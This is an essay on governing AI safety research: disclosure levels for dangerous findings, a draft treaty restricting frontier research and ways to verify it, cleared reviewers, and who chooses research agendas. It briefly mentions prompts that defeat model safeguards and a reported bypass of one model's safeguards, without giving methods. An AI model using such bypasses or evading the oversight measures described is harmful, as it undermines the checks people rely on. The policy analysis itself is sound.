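Supporters of open publication argue that secrecy gives power to whoever already has the knowledge, usually a large company or a government, and that a wider group of researchers will find defences sooner. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts both points but warns that AI systems that can make discoveries quickly could spread dangerous knowledge irreversibly. It therefore favours graded access, in which outside scientists can work with such systems while the most dangerous abilities stay restricted.

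*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that several developers already give national AI safety institutes many details of their evaluations. But fuller public reports would let more experts improve evaluation methods. Openness also lets outsiders see what AI laboratories are working on, which Shevlane and Dafoe considered necessary for holding the laboratories accountable.

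The argument about defences is weaker if researchers publish an attack without helping others defend against it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half had released their code or prompts. Only eight papers, four in each half, had disclosed a flaw, restricted access to their tools or given defenders advice specific to language models. Researchers who released their material were often aware of the danger, since 70% of them discussed possible misuse, compared with 44% of those who withheld it. Some researchers may have withheld their code for reasons unrelated to safety.

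Open publication by default is therefore most convincing for flaws that somebody can fix, especially when the authors help, and least convincing for knowledge about weapons, because publishing test answers won't produce a vaccine or a better way to detect an attack. Few supporters of openness would defend publishing those answers, so they too need a way to decide on exceptions.

### Listed exceptions and independent review

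*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code under which researchers publish everything unless they can document a reason not to. The code has four levels of disclosure. The last column gives examples of findings that might suit each level.

| Level | What the researchers release | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Code, test procedure, overall results and, where legal, data | A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used |
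| Public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, weights or attack details | A model's score on a weapons test, without the questions |
| Controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders only | The questions and answers, for a team that repeats the test |
| Delayed release | The existence of the finding now, the details later | A prompt that defeats safeguards, until the developer has a fix |

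Under the code, a committee must approve each restriction. The committee includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and at least one outside expert. They must write down who could misuse the material and in what way, how likely and serious the harm would be, whether a milder measure would be enough, which level of restriction they have chosen, and when they will reconsider it. Leaving out any of this is a reason to reject the restriction.

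The committee members then sign a public notice that describes in general terms what they have withheld. Anyone can challenge the restriction, and at least half of the committee that hears the challenge must be new members. The instruction that stopped CAISI's reports in June 2026 would not have met the requirements of this procedure, because the government published neither its reasons nor a date for reconsidering the instruction.

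Navaie puts the burden of proof on the people who want secrecy, which protects against blanket rules that are easy to impose and hard to end. But the reviewers may not be very independent, because the lead researcher helps judge the restriction and a company can replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the relevant knowledge is proprietary. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk still require a named external reviewer.

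The code also does more to prevent unnecessary secrecy than to prevent careless publication. The committee meets only when somebody proposes a restriction, so a researcher who doesn't notice a danger, or doesn't care, can publish without consulting it. Physicists made this kind of mistake in 1940 when they published the first step towards making plutonium. A journal or funder could require every author to answer a few questions about misuse, but this would add work for thousands of researchers whose papers are harmless.

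A list of exceptions also works poorly for safety methods that make models more capable. The committee has to describe who might misuse the material and how, but a better training method may have no particular misuser. People who want to restrict such a method are usually worried about the overall direction of AI development.

### Broad control of AI research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose restricting research for that reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. The group argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would stop the development of more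 capable general-purpose AI until researchers learn how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

The treaty would ban developers from using more than 10²⁴ calculations to train a model, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

These limits would soon fail if research continued, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 100, the gap between the two limits, in about 4.2 years. A developer could then match a model that had originally needed 10²⁴ operations while staying below the lower limit of 10²². The group calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100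 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10²² operations in about a week.

Progress could also come suddenly. By the same estimate, one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of progress. A different approach to AI might need far less computing power from the start.

Article VIII of the draft treaty therefore restricts research into methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train, methods for training it outside monitored data centres, better ways to manufacture AI chips, and better chip designs. An international body would classify this research as "controlled" or "prohibited". Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the body review it, and they would have to prevent prohibited research. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research, or help somebody in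 another country do it.

Many safety findings would fall outside the treaty's restrictions. A report on a weakness in an existing model's safeguards would not normally make AI more capable, so Article VIII would not cover it, although other laws might. It is less clear how Article VIII would apply to some alignment research, because it explicitly permits work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery but doesn't mention alignment. If a researcher discovered a training method that made models both more obedient and much more capable, the international body would have to decide which effect mattered more. This uncertainty is a problem because the treaty might end only after years of successful alignment research.

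The body could also answer researchers' questions, redefine the restricted subjects and move the boundary between the two categories. It would need these powers because nobody can list future discoveries. But a researcher could start a permitted project and find it prohibited a year later.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty. They also accept that a government could abuse the powers to monitor computers and track researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous to freedom, because one to ten people could control a superintelligence that obeyed its owners.

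That reply depends on the forecast behind it. If superintelligence is near and current methods would lead to disaster, giving up some useful research is a small loss. If it is decades away, governments would gain intrusive powers long before the danger arrived. In the United States, the ban on publishing would also face a constitutional challenge, and Mark and Scher expect courts to treat it as a prior restraint.

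### Checking a research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that governments could use to check whether others were obeying such a treaty. Some, such as rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants and sting operations, would detect secret projects. Others would apply to organisations that did legal research close to the forbidden kind. Scher, who also helped to write the draft treaty, deliberately remains "agnostic" about exactly which research would be forbidden.

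Suppose researchers at a large AI company want to test a new way of making a model more honest, and the treaty's inspectors class this as controlled research. The researchers would register their plan before starting, and the inspectors would check it, perhaps with automated tools. An AI system could screen the researchers' code as they worked and report only suspected violations, so inspectors would not have to see the company's secrets. Auditors might work at the company full-time, as inspectors have at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The researchers would also submit their results for review before publishing them.

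Inspectors could also check large training runs for new methods that matter to frontier AI. This could catch a group that developed a forbidden method in secret and then needed a monitored data centre to use it on a large model. Unless the rules made an exception, the checks could also prevent developers from using a new alignment method in the models where it was needed.

Scher concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict where research will lead, which is a serious problem for a system that reviews experiments before they are run. The honesty researchers may not know whether their method will also make the model more capable, and the inspectors are unlikely to know either. The ban fails if the inspectors approve too much, but approving too little would stop the alignment work that the treaty is supposed to make time for.

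Inspectors would also miss small projects. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to work out about half of the innovations in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. But proving that an idea works at full scale usually takes many more chips, which are easier to find. The problem would grow if AI systems could do the research, because a secret project would then need few human experts who might reveal it.

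Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If the guess is right, the ban would work mainly because most researchers obey the law. Law-abiding researchers would also be the most likely to avoid permitted subjects near a vague boundary, as American gun researchers did after 1996. The paper acknowledges that governments could use these measures for political repression, and that even well-meaning officials could damage research the treaty allowed.

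### Can cleared reviewers replace public scrutiny?

The most serious objection to secrecy is that it prevents outsiders from checking whether an AI system is safe. When a developer claims that a model will not help anybody build a weapon, the evidence is that people have tried hard to prove the claim wrong and failed. That evidence is much weaker if the only people who can try are the developer's own staff, who have an interest in the result.

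Companies in other industries have abused that position. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck, which for five years obscured evidence that its painkiller Vioxx could harm the heart. They do not accuse AI companies of anything comparable, but they find that AI developers' reports often leave out basic information about their tests. OpenAI, for instance, changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions when it evaluated its o3 model. The change may have improved the test, but outsiders can't judge the result unless the company documents such changes well.

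McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can check a test even if the developer withholds its dangerous parts from publication. They propose a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. The developer would publish how many questions it used, how it graded the answers, which safeguards were switched on and how human experts performed. It would give hazardous details only to an independent organisation, such as a national AI safety institute, and print that organisation's statement in the public report.

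A cleared reviewer can check some things better than the public can. She can read the actual test questions, judge whether they are hard enough, and perhaps test the model with its safeguards off. Ordinary readers could not safely do any of this, even with a detailed report.

Publication doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. Navaie examined ten published alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. Navaie assessed the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers with such a check could be as high as 28%. Still, the choice is often between a cleared reviewer and no reviewer.

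But the value of a reviewer's statement depends on the reviewer's independence. A company that chooses its own reviewer can avoid a strict one, and a reviewer who depends on the company for access has a reason to soften criticism. Several of the people who wrote the reporting standard work at METR and SecureBio, which test AI models and might get more work if companies adopted the standard. A government institute has less reason to please a company, but the government can silence it, as the White House reportedly did with CAISI. Foreign governments also may not trust its statements.

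Some of these weaknesses have practical remedies. A developer could use two reviewers from different countries, chosen by someone else. The reviewers could state what they had seen, how long they had, and whether they had repeated any tests. The reporting standard already calls for developers to describe notable disagreements about the results and state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. Reviewers would also need the right to publish their disagreement without permission from the company or a minister, as long as they left out the dangerous details.

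Cleared review works best when the secret part is small. If a company publishes its methods and overall results but withholds 200 test questions, outside scientists can still criticise most of the study, and the reviewers need to vouch only for the questions. If the methods and results are secret too, the public has to trust the reviewers' conclusion, and nobody else can point out what they missed. A few reviewers can confirm that a company ran its tests as described, but they are less likely than a large and varied group of outsiders to think of a new test. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon, rather than official testers, found the way around Fable's safeguards.

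## Who should choose what AI safety researchers study?

Outside researchers need funding and the freedom to choose their own questions before they can look for dangers that official testers miss. Scientists have argued since the 1930s about who should choose research questions. Some wanted a national plan, and others thought science would advance faster if nobody directed it.

### Planned science and free science

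J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and a Marxist, made the best-known case for planning research in *The Social Function of Science* (1939). He estimated that Britain spent about 0.1% of its national income on research, and he thought uncoordinated laboratories wasted much of that money. He wanted far more funding and a plan, written with scientists' help, to direct research towards needs such as food and health. His model was the Soviet Union, which he judged badly, since he later defended Lysenko.

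A planner who followed Bernal today would list the ways AI could cause serious harm, count the researchers working on each, and fund research on the neglected ones. AISI did something similar on a small scale when it chose Alignment Project areas that it thought the field underrated. But a planner has to know which dangers matter most, and experts disagree about that.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist at Manchester, thought no planner could know enough to direct science. In *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962), he compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle. If the helpers divide up the pieces and work separately, few of the pieces fit together, but they finish much sooner if they work in sight of one another and respond whenever somebody adds a piece. A supervisor who directed every move would limit the group to what one person could work out. Polanyi argued that scientists coordinate in the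 same way by reading each other's results, and that funders should therefore support the people and subjects that other scientists find most promising.

Polanyi also thought research was too unpredictable to steer. In January 1945 a BBC programme asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, and a few months later the atomic bomb exploded. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. The example supports his case less than it seems to, because a centrally directed project built the bomb. His argument is mainly about basic science, since he accepted that scientists might work on public tasks in an emergency and left aside most research in government and industrial laboratories.

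Polanyi's evidence against planning included a failed attempt by the Royal Society. In 1945 the committee that financed British universities asked the society to list neglected subjects. The physicist behind the request called the lists "rather disappointing", and the universities seem to have ignored them. This was a weak test of planning, since the universities did not have to follow the lists. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, takes Polanyi's warnings seriously but favors a more moderate version of his main conclusions.

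Only part of AI safety research resembles the science Polanyi described. Nobody can predict which experiment will explain how a neural network reaches its decisions, so that work suits researchers choosing their own projects. But a test of whether next month's model can help make a weapon has a fixed purpose and a deadline. Polanyi's jigsaw method also requires researchers to see each other's results. Companies keep many results on frontier models to themselves, and CAISI has stopped publishing its own, so safety researchers could not coordinate this way even if nobody directed them.

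Polanyi admitted that scientists sometimes suppress original work when they judge each other, but he accepted this in order to keep out cranks. AI safety research was itself unorthodox. Many AI researchers dismissed the dangers of advanced AI as speculation until well into the 2010s, and the field grew partly because private donors funded it anyway.

### Bush's compromise and Kitcher's ideal public

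Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, tried to combine public control with scientific freedom. In *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945; republished by NSF, 2023), he proposed a national foundation that would answer to the president and Congress. Its members would decide which universities got money, but the universities would control their own staff, methods and scope of research, which Bush called "of the utmost importance". He also wanted the foundation to be able to commit money for five years or more, because he thought research stopped being basic if funders expected immediate results.

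In 1947 President Truman vetoed a bill based on Vannevar Bush's plan for a science foundation, because the foundation's part-time members, not the president, would have controlled the choice of its director. Three years later Congress created the National Science Foundation, whose director the president appoints. Bush had wanted a single agency, but by then the navy and the National Institutes of Health were also funding universities, so the delay helped to give American scientists several public funders.

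By Bush's standards, AI Forge is a poor way to fund basic research, since it offers one-year projects on problems that agencies and companies chose. It may suit practical work better, because the sponsor of such work often knows what it needs.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher objected to leaving the choice to scientists and the people who fund them. In books from 2001 and 2011, he asked what research a well-informed public would choose. In his imagined procedure, described in *Science's Social Responsibility* in Issues in Science and Technology, people with different preferences learn about the science and one another's needs, then agree which problems matter and how much. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success, an arbitrator draws up several possible agendas, and the group votes. Kitcher rejected simple majority rule because it could produce "a tyranny of the ignorant", according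 to American Scientist.

Kitcher did not expect anyone to hold this debate, and thought a national version would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea". On his account, science only has to study what the ideal group would have chosen. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, objects that nobody can know what the group would have chosen. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to choose between a few principles of justice, and philosophers still dispute his result. Kitcher's group would have to choose among all available research projects on behalf of everyone, including people not yet born.

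Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, adds that the usual reasons for democracy don't require the research agenda to be set democratically. Voting may improve citizens' characters or lead to better policies, for example, but an imaginary vote can't improve anyone's character, and we are bad at predicting its result. Keren still accepts that we need some standard for judging research agendas. Critics have used such a standard to object that only a tenth of health research money goes to diseases that cause nine-tenths of the world's illness.

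A modest version of Kitcher's procedure already exists in medicine. Since 2004 the James Lind Alliance in Britain has brought patients, carers and doctors together to agree on the most important unanswered questions about particular illnesses. An AI version could ask nurses, teachers and benefit claimants what they need to know about the systems that affect them. They might well raise subjects that current funding calls leave out, such as whether companies keep their safety promises. But they would need experts to design the studies, and they might give too little weight to dangers that nobody has experienced yet.

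### Ministers, experts, companies and donors

In 2025, the British government widened AI safety research by launching the Alignment Project and narrowed it by removing bias from AISI's remit. Officials can also narrow an agency's work by giving it too much to do. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) lists 15 tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan gave CAISI, on top of six from the Commerce Secretary. The centre had 20 to 30 full-time employees.

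Mahmood wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. He wants Congress to establish CAISI in law, partly to protect its mission from political turnover, and to give it $50 million to $100 million a year. He also wants the law to bar the centre from work on diversity, equity and inclusion, although he says it has never done any. Such a law would make some of the current administration's priorities harder for later ones to change.

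Expert councils know the subject better than ministers do, but somebody has to decide who counts as an expert. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how experts judged the danger. A council of eminent computer scientists might therefore give safety little money, while a council of safety specialists would have an interest in giving it more. Reviewers can also be wary of new ideas. A 2016 study by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel medical research proposals.

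Companies have widened the field by developing new methods. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped establish training with human feedback, and Anthropic later did much to develop the study of models' internal workings. But companies choose topics partly for commercial reasons. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on how several AI systems behave together, on deliberately misaligned models built for study, or on designing systems to be safe from the start. They did not expect companies' incentives to study these subjects to grow much. Anthropic has since published several studies of misaligned models, so the forecast was too pessimistic about at least that subject.

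Companies can also stop their staff from publishing. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters reported that month that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and asked some authors to adopt a more positive tone. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months and had become reluctant to publish results that made its models look bad. DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year. Withholding unfavourable results makes a company's models look safer than its staff know them to be, though a short delay can protect a legitimate trade secret.

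A company can also drop a research programme quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned.

Donors supported AI safety research when few others would, but a handful of them provide most of the money. Researchers who depend on Open Philanthropy have reason to study the dangers it considers important. In 2024 Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main source of money, decided to stop funding several smaller subjects, reportedly including whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. A donor's collapse can be worse than a change in its priorities. The FTX Future Fund had promised more than $100 million to various causes, including AI safety, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it failed in November 2022. Many grantees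 never received their money, and the Alignment Research Center decided to return $1.25 million.

Keren's argument partly favours donors, because he thinks people should be free, within limits, to use their own property without asking voters. This supports a donor who pays for an unpopular study more than a company that refuses outside tests, because the company's models could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

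### A single state project

A government could choose the research agenda most directly by building advanced AI itself. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at practically any mental task. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, but proposes ways to make it safer.

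The central proposal is a board of civilian technical experts with the legal power to stop the project. At several points, such as before training a model and before using it for research, the project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Work would continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Any technical employee could also order an immediate halt to training, though longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could dispute it anonymously before a panel, with someone else presenting their case.

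Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, because nobody yet knows which will succeed. The board, the safety teams, the project's leaders and a division for international affairs would share decisions such as which lines to pursue. This arrangement would keep the project from relying on one idea, but it would not help a researcher whose idea all four groups rejected.

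A central project would have an advantage over competing companies because it could set one rule for when to stop without worrying that a less careful American rival would overtake it. But the government would then employ the researchers, choose their subjects, control the models and decide what to publish. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might be able to monopolise the necessary computing power under an existing defence law, though experts dispute this. If the government did so, nobody outside the project could check its results on a model of similar ability. Only research on verifying international agreements would clearly be more open, because Hastings-Woodhouse would put it outside the main project, with lighter security and possibly foreign partners.

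The board might also be less independent than it looks. Hastings-Woodhouse models it partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has five members with fixed terms and can issue binding rules. In June 2025, three months before the paper appeared, President Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, about four years before his term ended. Hanson said Trump had dismissed him without cause. A president who wanted to build AGI quickly could try to dismiss board members who voted to stop.

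### Which protections have held?

Britain has traditionally protected research through arm's-length funding, often called the Haldane principle after Richard Haldane, who chaired a review of government in 1918. The principle is that decisions on individual proposals are best made after an evaluation of their quality and likely impact, such as peer review. Since 2017 the law has required ministers to take the principle into account when they fund or direct UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder.

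The principle doesn't stop ministers from cutting the budget. When the government reduced overseas aid in 2021, UKRI was £120 million short of what it had promised to international projects, and it reduced or ended grants that reviewers had approved. The principle also gives little protection against informal pressure. In October 2023 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, publicly complained about what members of a UKRI advisory group had posted on social media about the war in Gaza. UKRI suspended the group within days, though an investigation later cleared the members. The 2017 law does not cover AISI's grants, because AISI belongs to a government department.

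A right to publish works best when researchers secure it before they start. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, found that cheaper versions of a thyroid drug worked as well as the one made by her study's sponsor. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish, so she withdrew her paper in early 1995, shortly before the journal JAMA planned to print it. The paper appeared in 1997.

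Canadian government scientists did better. In 2013, when the government strictly controlled their contact with journalists, 90% of those who answered a union survey felt unable to speak freely about their work. Their union negotiated a contractual right to speak in late 2016, and in the 2017 survey the share was about half. A new government had also relaxed the rules, so the contract explains only part of the change. A right to speak to reporters is also easier to grant than a right to publish sensitive evaluations, which at a testing centre would need an exception for dangerous details.

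Fixed terms have recently given American officials little protection. The director of the National Science Foundation has a six-year term, but the president can end it early. Sethuraman Panchanathan resigned from the post in April 2025 with more than a year left, while the administration was cutting the agency's grants and staff. Hanson had stronger protection, because the president can legally dismiss nuclear commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty, but he lost his post anyway. The White House pushed out CAISI's director within days, and he had no fixed term to make his removal conspicuous.

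When one funder withdraws from a subject, other independent funders can keep the research going, as private donors did for stem-cell research at leading universities. Scientific opinion can be wrong, and a second funder with different judges gives an unorthodox idea another chance. Polanyi, by contrast, thought the number of funders did not matter as long as each followed scientific opinion. But other funders can take a long time to act. American gun researchers had little funding for about 20 years after 1996, until California provided $5 million for a university research centre and a private foundation put $20 million into a national programme.

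International programmes can continue when one government loses interest. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* came out even though, according to TIME, the United States declined to endorse it. Programmes that give out money are more exposed to disputes between governments. A disagreement over Northern Ireland kept Britain out of the European Union's main research programme from 2021 until 2024, although the British government paid for many of the grants its researchers would have received.

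### Does independence weaken democratic control?

These protections stop elected officials from doing things that voters may want. Truman made this objection to Bush's foundation, and the Trump administration now makes it to peer review. It is a serious objection because specialists in a small field may favour their colleagues' projects or exaggerate the importance of their own subject.

But elected officials can control public research without choosing the experiments. Under Bush's plan they would set the budget, audit the spending and hold the foundation responsible for its performance. They could also order more research on a particular danger or close a programme that failed. They would lose the power to reject a study because they disliked its likely result.

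Hastings-Woodhouse draws on a 1983 report by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, which distinguished between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it. How much a model helps somebody make a weapon is a factual question, and an election can't change the answer. But scientists have no special authority to decide how much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits, because that is a value judgement. Independent researchers could therefore design the test and publish its overall result, while ministers decided whether to allow the model. Voters could then compare the decision with the evidence, which would make it easier to hold the ministers responsible.

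The division is less clear when a government chooses which risks to study, because testing whether AI systems help with weapons, but not whether they treat people unfairly, is a value judgement. Elected officials have a good claim to make that choice with public money, if they explain it openly and leave others free to fund what they omit. They have a much weaker claim to stop the work altogether. If a government withdraws from safety research in the name of accountability, companies and donors, whom voters can't remove, will choose more of the agenda.
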